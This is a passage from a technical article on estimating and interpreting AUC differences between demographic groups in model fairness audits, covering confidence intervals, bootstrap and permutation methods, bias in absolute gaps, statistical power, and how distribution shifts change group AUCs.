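| Number of pairs, mn | 2,250,000 | 14,400 |
| Variance | 0.00012 | 0.00186 |
| Standard error | 0.011 | 0.043 |

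The gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.044, and its 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. Group b supplies 94% of the variance. Most of that comes from the term with Q₂, which after division by mn is roughly (Q₂ − A²)/m and so depends on the number of positives. About 90% of the uncertainty in the gap comes from the 40 positives in group b, although the audit covers 5,400 people. Collecting more data therefore helps only if it includes more of them:

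| Sample | Standard error of AUC(b) | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Ten times as many people in group a | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Ten times as many negatives in group b | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Ten times as many positives in group b | 0.016 | 0.019 |

The same arithmetic gives the sample size for a planned audit. An audit has an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level if the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.12 in this audit. Detecting a gap of 0.05 with the same probability would take about 375 positives in group b and nine negatives per positive. With 140 positives, the interval for an observed gap of 0.05 would barely exclude zero.

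The formula usually gives results close to those of DeLong's method. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two on forty tests of drug-screening software and found good agreement, with the two largest disagreements in tests with only 8 and 16 positives. But the formula doesn't account for the shape of the ROC curve. In the earlier example of crossing curves, both groups have an AUC of 0.75. With 40 positives and 360 negatives in each group, the formula gives a standard error of 0.046 for both, while the true values are 0.052 for group a and 0.028 for group b. DeLong's method is therefore preferable when the scores are available.

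### Resampling people

The bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples from the existing data. For an AUC gap, the analyst splits the test set into four strata (positives and negatives in each group), then draws from each stratum, with replacement, as many cases as it contains. The analyst computes both AUCs and their difference, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses 500 resamples, stratified by class and protected attribute, for its fairness measures, and 2,000 resamples for differences in AUC between models.

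Stratifying keeps the number of positives in each group fixed. Without it, about 2% of resamples from the seven people in group a would contain no positives, so the AUC of those resamples would be undefined. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* resamples within each subgroup but not within each class, and skips any resample with only one class.

Cases are often not independent, since one patient may have several scans and one student may answer hundreds of questions. Resampling individual rows then treats repeated measurements of one person as new people, which usually makes the interval too narrow. Resampling people and keeping all of each person's rows avoids this. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, which audits models that predict students' answers, resamples students for this reason. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) resamples the identities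 of the people shown in videos. It has only 70 identities, and the interval for every AUC gap it reports includes zero, which the paper attributes to a lack of power and not to equal performance.

To estimate how a model will do at new hospitals, the resampling should draw whole hospitals. A hospital usually treats members of both groups, so the groups' AUCs may rise and fall together across hospitals, in which case the variance of the gap is not the sum of their variances. Computing both AUCs from the same resample accounts for this. An interval based on only four or five hospitals is still unreliable, however many patients each one has.

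Intervals need extra care near an AUC of 1. For an AUC of 0.97 with 20 positives and 180 negatives, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is 0.027, so the plain interval runs from 0.92 to 1.02, beyond the highest possible value. A logit interval avoids this. It transforms the AUC to ln(A / (1 − A)), divides the standard error by A(1 − A), computes the interval on that scale and transforms the ends back. The result here is 0.84 to 0.995, which extends much further down than up. If group a has AUC A with interval (l_A, u_A) and group b has AUC B with interval (l_B, u_B), an interval for the gap that keeps this asymmetry is

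lower end = A − B − √[(A − l_A)² + (u_B − B)²]

upper end = A − B + √[(u_A − A)² + (B − l_B)²]

If every positive in a small group scores higher than every negative, all placement values are 1, and both DeLong's method and the bootstrap give a standard error of zero. The logit of the AUC is also undefined. An analyst can still roughly estimate the uncertainty by using the Hanley–McNeil formula with a plausible AUC below 1, such as 0.95.

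### One fixed model or a way of making models

All of these intervals describe one particular model. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's method treats the trained model as fixed and accounts only for the variation from testing it on different people. This is the right uncertainty for a hospital auditing a model it already uses.

A researcher who wants to know whether a training method produces gaps needs a wider confidence interval, because a new training sample or random seed would produce a different model with a different gap. The only general way to measure this variation is to repeat the training. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows how much the variation can matter for small groups, though it uses the rate of positive predictions instead of AUC. For one small group in the COMPAS data, a rule based only on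 the point estimate would have found a violation in roughly half of the splits into training and test data, while a test that allowed for the group's size gave the same result in every split.

### Why unsigned gaps come out too large

Sampling error pushes a signed gap up as often as down, so on average the estimate is right. An absolute gap has no such balance. If two groups have the same true AUC, any error in either direction gives a positive number. The highest-minus-lowest gap adds a further problem, because with more groups it becomes more likely that one estimate is too high by luck and another too low. Suppose that every group has the same true AUC and a standard error of 0.03, with errors that are independent and follow a normal distribution:

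| Number of groups | Average gap by chance | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.134 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.150 |

A model with no true difference in AUC between groups would show an average gap of 0.07 across five groups. An audit that found a gap of 0.07 by race and 0.03 by sex might report a racial disparity even if the gaps differed only because race had more categories.

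Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the highest-minus-lowest difference. They recommend summarizing many groups by the variance of their results, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance between groups plus the mean of the squared standard errors, so subtracting that mean removes the bias. A negative result is set to zero. For example, five groups with AUCs of 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.76 have a range of 0.08 and a variance of 0.00092. If each standard error is 0.03, sampling error accounts for 0.00090 of that variance, leaving 0.00002, which is a standard deviation of about 0.004 between the true AUCs.

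Each bootstrap resample adds a second round of sampling error to the first, so an ordinary bootstrap interval for the variance doesn't solve the problem. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much in each resample, which they call a double correction. They tested it in simulations with 100 groups averaging 50 people each, using proportions such as accuracy. The figures below show how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance in 1,000 runs of each simulation.

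| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. In a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age, but both double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest racial group made up only 0.9% of the test set. For AUC, DeLong's variance can replace the squared standard error of a proportion.

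ABROCA, the area between two ROC curves, has the same bias more strongly, because the curves can cross by chance, which adds area even when the two AUCs are equal. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups with identical true curves and an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 97.5% of the values were above 0.03, so a researcher could easily conclude that a model was biased when it performed equally well on both groups. The distribution was also skewed towards high values, especially when one group or one outcome was rare.

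### Shuffled labels and many comparisons

A permutation test estimates how large a gap would be if group membership were unrelated to the scores. The analyst shuffles the group labels and recomputes the gap many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. Shuffling separately among positives and among negatives preserves each group's prevalence. Since the shuffled gaps have the same upward bias as the real one, the test works for absolute gaps, ranges and ABROCA. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, recommends it for ABROCA after finding that no standard distribution fits that measure well.

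However, shuffling assumes that the groups have identical score distributions, not just equal AUCs. In the example of crossing curves, the AUCs are equal but the standard errors were 0.052 and 0.028. If group a has only 40 positives and 360 negatives while group b is very large, the shuffled data consist mostly of scores from b. The standard error they give for the small group is then near 0.028, which is too low, so the test would find too many gaps. Dividing the gap by its DeLong standard error, in the real data and in each shuffle, largely removes this problem when samples are not too small.

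Audits often test many groups at once. With twenty independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten gaps, each interval then extends 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96, making it 43% wider. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, rather than the chance of any false finding. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and treats that one and all smaller ones as significant. For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.60, three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg and one under Bonferroni.

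*Accuracy Is Not Enough* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 44 tests and marks any finding that is no longer significant after the correction. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* makes no adjustment for multiple testing across its four protected attributes and three regions, on the grounds that its audit is descriptive. Omitting the adjustment is defensible if readers treat the results as leads to follow up, but not if anyone picks out the largest gap as a finding.

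### What small samples can show

Recent audits suggest that many studies are too small to detect the gaps they test for. In Borchers's simulations, a test set of 1,000 people, half in each group, gave the ABROCA test 80% power only when the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For a difference of 0.05, power was well below 80% even with 2,000 people. Power was also low with 2,000 people and a difference of 0.1 when 90% of the people belonged to one group or had the same outcome.

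*KAISEN* tested its audit method on synthetic patients, with 16 diseases and 15 ways of dividing people into groups, such as income or age. There were 78 groups, counting three combinations such as race with insurance. The median group had 308 test patients and the smallest had 30. For each division, the paper computed the smallest difference in error rates that it could reliably detect, based on the positives in the smallest group. In 12 of the 15 divisions, the observed difference was below that minimum. Age was one of them, with a difference of 0.113 against a detectable minimum of 0.329, so the lack of significant results for age is not evidence of equal performance. But the minimum is only a rough guide, because seven of those 12 divisions still gave significant results in all 16 diseases.

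These tests concern error rates at a cut-off. *KAISEN* reports AUC gaps without testing them, but one of its results illustrates the upward bias in absolute gaps. For diabetes, the absolute AUC gap between the sexes averaged 0.023 over three runs, although the researchers had built in no disparity by sex. Two groups with equal true AUCs, each estimated with a standard error of 0.02, would show about the same average gap by chance.

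The bootstrap's confidence regions can also contain the true values less often than stated. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares the bootstrap with empirical likelihood, which finds how far the data must be reweighted to fit a proposed set of group differences. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 cases and two to ten groups, the bootstrap's 95% regions contained the true differences 89% to 93% of the time, against 94% to 95% for empirical likelihood. A faster version of empirical likelihood fell to 91% with ten groups and 2,000 cases. The bootstrap did not improve with more data, which suggests a flaw in the particular bootstrap procedure, not just small samples. The simulations used squared prediction error, and the theory covers averages over individuals. AUC is an average over pairs, so neither the bootstrap's low coverage nor empirical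 likelihood's improvement necessarily applies to it.

Searching for the worst group makes false findings even more likely. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) built a tool that searches groups defined by combinations of features, such as rural women, for unusually low AUC. They split each dataset into four parts, for training, searching, testing and final evaluation. To test a group, the tool draws 1,000 random sets of people with the same size and class balance and checks how often their AUC is as low as the group's. It then corrects for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid when groups overlap.

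A plain search for the lowest AUC in five datasets returned groups averaging 22 to 29 people, and only one of the 25 top results passed the test. When the search favoured larger groups with a better balance of outcomes, 99 of the top 100 groups passed in the largest dataset (199,523 people), but none of 41 passed in the smallest (690 people). Across all the datasets in the study, almost no groups passed when fewer than 2,500 cases were available for the search.

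### Has the gap changed?

To find out whether a gap has changed between source and target, the quantity to estimate is a difference of differences:

change = [AUC_tgt(a) − AUC_tgt(b)] − [AUC_src(a) − AUC_src(b)]

If the four samples have no people in common, the variance of the change in the gap is the sum of the four AUC variances. Suppose that the audit above, with a gap of 0.05, describes the source, and that a target sample with the same standard errors has a gap of 0.10. The target interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19 and excludes zero, while the source interval of −0.04 to 0.14 includes it. The change of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.063 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.17, so the gap may not have grown at all. Detecting a change as reliably as a gap of the same size requires source and target samples that are each about twice as large as the single sample needed to detect the gap, or about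 four times the data in total.

The calculation is different when the samples overlap, for instance because a hospital scores the same patients in two successive years. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of a difference between two correlated AUCs as

Var(AUC₁ − AUC₂) = Var(AUC₁) + Var(AUC₂) − 2 Cov(AUC₁, AUC₂)

A positive covariance makes the estimate of the change more precise. If the source and target AUCs of each group have a correlation of 0.5, its standard error falls from 0.063 to 0.044. The simplest way to include the covariance is to resample people, keep each person's source and target records together, and recompute all four AUCs each time. The same pairing helps when comparing mitigation settings on one test set.

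The source AUCs must come from people who were not in the training data. A model usually ranks its training cases better than new cases, and this difference may be larger in a small group. The gap could therefore seem to widen in the target even if the population had not changed.

### A target without labels

A model is often used in a new setting before the outcomes there are known. The target AUC can still be estimated from source outcomes and target features if the shift within each group is a pure covariate shift. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) gives conditions under which this works for many performance measures, even if the prediction model is misspecified.

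The weighting approach gives each source case in a group the weight

w(x) = P_tgt(X = x ∣ A) / P_src(X = x ∣ A)

which is how much more common such people are in the target. Because P(Y ∣ X, A) is the same in both places, positives and negatives with features x become more common by the same factor. Each pair then counts in proportion to the product of its two weights:

weighted AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ h(i, j) / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ

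In the fourteen-case example, suppose the features of people scoring below 0.5 are twice as common in the target, relative to everyone else's. Those people get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. Group a then earns 23 points out of 28, for an AUC of 0.82, and group b earns 14½ out of 24, for an AUC of 0.60. The estimated gap rises from 0.17 to 0.22.

Weighting also needs overlap. Every kind of person in the target must occur in the source, because no weight can make up for people who are absent. If some kinds are merely rare in the source, their weights are large and a few cases dominate the estimate. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If four of the 40 positives in the small group have a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 13. The weights are also estimates, and according to *Semi-supervised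 Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022), the method can perform poorly if they are badly estimated. A bootstrap should therefore re-estimate the weights in each resample.

An alternative is to fit an outcome model on source data and use it to predict the probability that each person in the target is positive. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives weighting and outcome-model estimators for AUC, and a "doubly robust" combination that remains valid in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. Even this combination assumes that the outcome depends on the features in the same way in the source and target. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) instead makes an assumption about how groups and labels change together. Some such assumption is unavoidable, and target features alone can't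 confirm it. The best check is a modest sample of target outcomes with enough positives from the smaller group.

### Steps of a sound estimate

1. Choose the groups, the direction of the subtraction and the comparisons before looking at the results, and use people who played no part in training.
2. Count the positives and negatives in each group. Use the Hanley–McNeil formula to work out the smallest gap that the data could reliably detect.
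3. Report each group's AUC with its own interval, on the logit scale if it is close to 1.
4. Report the signed gap. Add the DeLong variances if the cases are independent and the groups share nobody. Otherwise, resample whole people or sites and compute both AUCs in each resample.
5. With several groups, compare the range with what chance would produce, or estimate the variance between groups with sampling error removed. Correct for every comparison made, including those left out of the write-up.
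6. For a claim about shift, put the interval on the change in the gap. If the target has no labels, state the assumption that replaces them and report the effective number of positives in each group.
7. Decide how large a gap would matter in practice. If the interval contains both zero and gaps of that size, report that the data can't settle the question, not that the model treats the groups equally.

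## Which shifts change a group's AUC and which leave it unchanged

A shift can change a group's AUC only if it changes the score distribution of the group's positives or negatives in a way that alters how often positives outscore negatives. With the model held fixed, changes in prevalence or group shares alone leave the AUC unchanged, as does a strictly increasing transformation of one group's scores. Covariate, outcome and presentation shift can all change it.

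### Changes that leave it alone

In a pure prevalence shift within group a, P(Y ∣ A = a) changes while P(X ∣ Y, A = a) does not. Because the score f(X) is a function of the features, for any set of scores B and for y = 0 or 1

P_tgt(f(X) ∈ B ∣ Y = y, A = a) = P_src(f(X) ∈ B ∣ Y = y, A = a)

When only a group's prevalence changes, its positives and negatives keep their score distributions. The true and false positive rates therefore stay the same at every cut-off, and so do the ROC curve and the AUC. Asiaee and Aryan prove this for prevalence changes that differ from group to group.

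Other measures do move. If π is the prevalence in the group, then

share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

In the first section's example, 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people have the symptom. Used as a yes-or-no score, the symptom has an AUC of 0.80 at any prevalence. But when prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the share of people flagged rises from 26% to 38%, and the chance that a flagged person is sick roughly doubles. In Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic data, the difference between two groups' flagged shares ranged from near zero to over 0.2 as prevalence changed, while the difference in their error rates stayed at about 0.03.

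If group shares P(A) change but P(X, Y ∣ A) stays the same, all within-group and cross-group AUCs stay the same. For example, AUC(a) is defined only among people with A = a, so it does not depend on P(A). Pooled AUC can still change when group shares do.

In the third case, a strictly increasing function g is applied to every score in group a. Then g(S⁺) > g(S⁻) exactly when S⁺ > S⁻, and ties remain ties, so AUC(a) stays the same. For example, the usual correction for a change in prevalence adds the same constant to the log-odds of everyone in a group. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the correction multiplies everyone's odds by 3.9, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 49%. This repairs calibration and changes how the group ranks against others, but it doesn't change the ranking within the group. The function has to be strictly increasing because a flat stretch creates ties. Capping every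 score at 0.4 in the fourteen-case example lowers AUC(a) from 0.79 to 0.75.

| Measure | Prevalence changes in one group | Group shares change | Increasing function of one group's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Cross-group AUC | Fixed | Fixed | Can change |
| Pooled AUC | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Error rates in a group at one cut-off | Fixed | Fixed | Can change |
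| Share of a group flagged | Can change | Fixed | Can change |
| Calibration in a group | Can change | Fixed | Can change |

These results hold only for a fixed model. If developers retrain it on target data, f changes and any of the AUCs may change.

### Changes that can move it

A simple example shows the effect of the other shifts. Half of a group has a high test reading and half has a low one. The risk of being positive is 80% with a high reading and 20% with a low one, and the model uses these risks as its scores. When a score has only two values, the AUC is ½(1 + TPR − FPR), where TPR is the share of positives with the high score and FPR is the share of negatives with the high score.

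| | Positives with a high reading | Negatives with a high reading | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Covariate shift: only 10% of people have a high reading | 31% | 3% | 0.64 |
| Outcome shift: the risks become 60% and 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Presentation shift: fewer positives have a high reading | 60% | 20% | 0.70 |

Every predicted risk is still correct after the covariate shift, but the AUC falls because most positives now come from the large group with low readings, where they tie with most of the negatives. A covariate shift can also leave the AUC unchanged. If the share of people with a high reading rose from 10% to 90%, the prevalence would rise from 26% to 74%, but the AUC would still be 0.64. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) describes a similar case with continuous risks, in which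 one change raises the AUC and another cancels it out.

The same paper links these results to the direction of causation. A prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. If patients' characteristics change but the mechanism doesn't, P(Y ∣ X) is stable, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUC can change. A diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. If only the frequency of the disease changes, P(X ∣ Y) is stable, so the AUC stays the same but calibration changes.

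van Amsterdam simulated both kinds of task in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. The settings chosen for the prognostic task imply AUCs of about 0.70, 0.65 and 0.61. The last two have the same prevalence, one third, so prevalence can't explain the difference between them. In the diagnostic task the AUC is 0.76 in all three places, although the prevalence rises from 20% to 50%.

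### Do new cases look like old ones?

The result for prevalence assumes that additional positives resemble the existing ones, which is often untrue. Suppose the disease in the symptom example becomes twice as common, but the new cases are mild and only 40% of them have the symptom. Half of all cases are now new, so 60% of sick people have the symptom instead of 80%, and the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If this happens in only one of two groups whose AUCs were equal, a gap of 0.10 opens between them. This is partly a presentation shift, because P(X ∣ Y) has changed along with the prevalence.

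Medical researchers call the variation in a test's performance between populations the spectrum effect. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons for it: populations differ in disease severity, and most tests cut a continuous trait at a threshold. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have a lower true positive rate and a lower false positive rate where the disease is rarer. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a large sample of diagnostic studies. But in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013), prevalence had a significant effect on at least one of the two rates in only 35% of the meta-analyses, and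 the true positive rate showed no systematic trend.

A pure prevalence shift would leave the true and false positive rates unchanged, so the premise that only prevalence shifts does not always hold. But the AUC can stay the same even when both rates change. For example, if hospital patients, sick and healthy alike, have readings five points higher than patients in general practice, both rates rise at a given cut-off but the ROC curve stays the same. In other cases where both rates rise, the AUC may rise or fall, so we can't tell from the reviews' findings on the two rates whether or how it changed.

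van Amsterdam looked at AUC directly, using published validations of cardiovascular prediction models. The relative change in AUC between the original study and later ones varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models. Many diagnostic models also include causes of the disease, such as age, so they aren't pure examples of reasoning from effect to cause.

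An auditor with labels from both populations can check whether only prevalence has shifted for a particular group. If so, the group's AUC should be stable and its calibration should have changed. If the AUC has changed by more than sampling error allows, something else has shifted too. If neither AUC nor calibration has changed, the two populations may be too similar to test this, as van Amsterdam points out.

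### How large the gap can be

When positives or negatives differ between groups, the size of the difference limits the AUC gap. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that distributions P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its averages under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q).

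Let P⁺ₐ and P⁻ₐ be the score distributions of positives and negatives in group a, and P⁺_b and P⁻_b those in group b. The derivation swaps one distribution at a time, with a cross-group AUC as the halfway point:

|AUC(a) − xAUC(b, a)| ≤ TV(P⁺ₐ, P⁺_b)

|xAUC(b, a) − AUC(b)| ≤ TV(P⁻ₐ, P⁻_b)

Both AUCs in the first line use the negatives of group a, so only the positives differ. Each AUC is the average share of those negatives that a positive outscores, and this share lies between 0 and 1, so the inequality follows. The second line holds for the same reason with the roles reversed. Adding the two gives

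|AUC(a) − AUC(b)| ≤ TV(P⁺ₐ, P⁺_b) + TV(P⁻ₐ, P⁻_b)

In the table above, the starting group and the presentation-shift group have positives that are 0.20 apart and identical negatives, so the AUC gap between them can be at most 0.20. The actual gap is 0.10. In other cases the gap equals the bound. If every positive in group a outscores every negative, and group b is the same except that 10% of its positives score below every negative, then the bound and the gap are both 0.10.

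Groups whose score distributions are far apart can have different AUCs, but they don't have to. If group b's scores are a copy of group a's with 10 added to each, and all of a's scores lie between 0 and 1, the distributions don't overlap. Both distances are 1 and the bound is 2, which rules out nothing, yet the gap is zero. This happens because the distances, unlike the AUC, depend on the scale of the scores. The positives' placement values, which the previous section used for standard errors, don't depend on that scale. Their average is the AUC, so the gap is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' placement distributions, which is zero in this example.

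Two groups' placement distributions can be far apart even when there is no AUC gap. In the earlier example of two crossing ROC curves, the distributions are 0.75 apart while both AUCs are 0.75. Whether an AUC gap appears depends on how the groups differ, for instance whether the scoring rule that suits one group has rotated away from the rule that suits the other.

The same argument applies to one group before and after a shift:

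|AUC_tgt(a) − AUC_src(a)| ≤ TV(P⁺_src, P⁺_tgt) + TV(P⁻_src, P⁻_tgt)

If 10% of a group's positives in the target are a new kind of case and nothing else about P(X ∣ Y) has changed, the group's AUC can change by at most 0.10, whatever scores the model gives the new cases. The gap between two groups can change by at most the sum of their limits. A pure prevalence shift leaves each group's P(X ∣ Y) unchanged, so both limits are zero and neither group's AUC changes.

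*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for errors in recorded group membership. If no within-group or cross-group AUC exceeds the pooled AUC under the recorded group labels, then under the correct labels each of these AUCs exceeds the pooled AUC by at most a total variation distance. This is the distance between the distributions of positive–negative pairs selected by the recorded labels and by the correct ones. The theorem doesn't address shifts from source to target.

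### General fairness bounds and AUC

Other researchers have bounded how much worse a fairness measure can get when the data shift, mostly for yes-or-no decisions. In Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, each group's distribution may move by a limited amount, and the bound is the worst disparity that any allowed target could produce. For two groups under covariate shift, they show that the difference in the shares flagged grows by at most

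Σ_g √(β_g (1 − β_g) Var(w_g))

where β_g is the share of group g flagged in the source and w_g is the covariate-shift weight w(x) from the previous section. With half of each group flagged and a variance of 0.04 in both, the disparity can grow by 0.20. When only prevalence changes, the limit is the change in each group's prevalence times |TPR − FPR|, added over the two groups. For the symptom example that is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, which is exactly the rise from 26% to 38%.

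Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measure shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. By this measure, a tiny change in everyone's readings is a tiny shift, even though the total variation distance could be 1. Their audit finds the largest unfairness among all distributions within a chosen distance of the data. It keeps the mix of groups and labels fixed and lets only the distribution of features within each combination of group and label change. This restriction wouldn't matter for a within-group AUC, which doesn't depend on that mix.

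Neither paper gives a bound for AUC. Chen and colleagues' general definition could accommodate an AUC gap if a score replaced the predicted label, but the bounds they work out are for the shares flagged and the true positive rates. Ehyaei and colleagues audit decisions at a cut-off. Error rates at one cut-off reveal little about the AUC, but error rates at all cut-offs limit it. The AUC gap can't exceed the largest difference in true positive rate at any cut-off plus the largest difference in false positive rate at any cut-off, because raising a positive's score never reduces the number of negatives it outscores. A guarantee on error rates would therefore also limit the AUC gap if it held at every cut-off at once.

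### When the best possible predictor performs unequally

Even an optimal model can perform unequally across groups when source and target match. Pfohl and colleagues show this in six settings, which are combinations of the shifts above, treated as differences between groups. In the first three rows of the table below, the features cause the outcome, and in the last three the outcome causes the features. In their diagrams, group membership is associated with unobserved factors, such as living conditions, that influence the features or the outcome, but it is not itself a cause.

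They say a variable explains a difference in performance if the difference disappears when the variable has the same distribution in every group. They test this by reweighting the data. The table gives the explaining variable for the best predictor that uses only the features and for the best one that also uses each person's group. The last column applies the results of this section to the AUC.

| How the groups differ | Explains the difference, features only | Explains the difference, features and group | Must the best predictor's AUCs be equal? |
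|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features or score | Features or score | No |
| Outcome shift | Neither features, label nor score | Score | No |
| Covariate and outcome shift | Neither features, label nor score | Score | No |
| Prevalence shift | Label | Score | Yes |
| Presentation shift | Neither features, label nor score | Score | No |
| Prevalence and presentation shift | Neither features, label nor score | Score | No |

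Only prevalence shift guarantees equal AUCs across groups, and other measures can still differ under it. A model that uses only the features gives positives the same score distribution in both groups, and likewise negatives, so the AUCs are equal. The best predictor that also uses group membership adjusts its scores for prevalence, which makes error rates at a shared cut-off differ between groups. The AUCs stay equal because the adjustment is strictly increasing within each group and so doesn't change the ranking. A poorly fitted model that uses group membership may have unequal AUCs.

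In the paper's prevalence-shift simulation, positives and negatives in both groups have normally distributed features with means two standard deviations apart, but the prevalence is 50% in one group and 10% in the other. The best possible AUC is 0.92 in both groups. In the presentation-shift simulation, the prevalence is 50% in both groups, but the means are two standard deviations apart in one group and only one in the other. The best possible AUCs are then 0.92 and 0.76, even for a predictor that is given each person's group, so the 0.16 gap comes from the features. The second group's best possible AUC could rise only with features that separate its positives from its negatives more clearly.

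When the model isn't given group membership, no single variable explains the difference in four of the six settings, because the same features correspond to different risks in different groups and the model has to average over those risks. The exception is when the features almost determine the group, as they may in some medical images. The best predictor can then treat each group separately without having group membership as an input, and the features explain the difference whatever its cause. When group membership is an input, the best predictor's scores are the true risks given all its inputs, and their distribution always explains the difference.

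## Gaps caused by differences in the spread of risk

A perfectly calibrated model can rank people better within one group than within another just because the first group's risks are more spread out. Suppose half the people in group a have a 10% risk of a positive outcome and the other half a 90% risk, while in group b the risks are 30% and 70%. A model that gives everyone their true risk as a score has an AUC of 0.90 in group a and 0.70 in group b. People in group b with a 70% risk turn out negative more often than people in group a with a 90% risk, so a negative scores higher than a positive more often in group b. Risk here means the probability of a positive outcome given the features the model uses, so different features would give different risks.

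### From spread to AUC

Draw two people at random from one group, with risks R and R′. The average risk is the prevalence π. Exactly one of the two is positive with probability R(1 − R′) + R′(1 − R), which averages 2π(1 − π) over all draws. The model orders such a pair correctly if the positive is the person with the higher risk. This gives

AUC = E[max(R, R′) × (1 − min(R, R′))] / (2π(1 − π))

where ties count as half automatically. The larger risk times the smaller one is just RR′, which averages π². The larger risk equals the midpoint of the two plus half their distance, so it averages π + ½E|R − R′|. The numerator is therefore π(1 − π) + ½E|R − R′|, and

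AUC = ½ + E|R − R′| / (4π(1 − π))

In group a, two randomly chosen people have different risks half the time. When their risks differ, they are 0.8 apart, so E|R − R′| is 0.4. The prevalence is ½, so the denominator is 1 and the AUC is 0.90. In group b, E|R − R′| is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.70.

The denominator matters when outcomes are rare, because the AUC depends on the spread of risk relative to the prevalence. If half a group has a risk of 1% and half a risk of 9%, the average difference in risk is only 0.04, but the AUC is 0.71, slightly higher than in group b. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, measures this relative spread. For risks, it is E|R − R′| / 2π. When the outcome is rare, the AUC of a calibrated model is about ½ plus half the Gini coefficient of risk.

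### How a covariate shift moves the gap

Suppose a clinic sees four kinds of people, with risks of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, and the model scores each kind correctly. The table shows three mixes, all with a prevalence of 50%.

| Shares with risks of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% | Average difference between two risks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.350 | 0.85 |
| 5%, 45%, 45%, 5% | 0.238 | 0.74 |
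| 45%, 5%, 5%, 45% | 0.398 | 0.90 |

If both groups start with the even mix, there is no gap. Suppose local doctors then handle the clearest cases in group b themselves, those with very low or very high risk, and refer mainly the doubtful ones. Group b now has the second mix, and a gap of 0.11 opens, although the model and the risk of each kind of person haven't changed. If the change had happened in group a instead, the gap would be −0.11, and if it had happened in both, the gap would still be zero. A gap of 0.05 opens if group a changes to the third mix while group b keeps the even mix. Retraining on the same features can't close any of these gaps, because the scores are already the true risks.

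### Case mix in external validation

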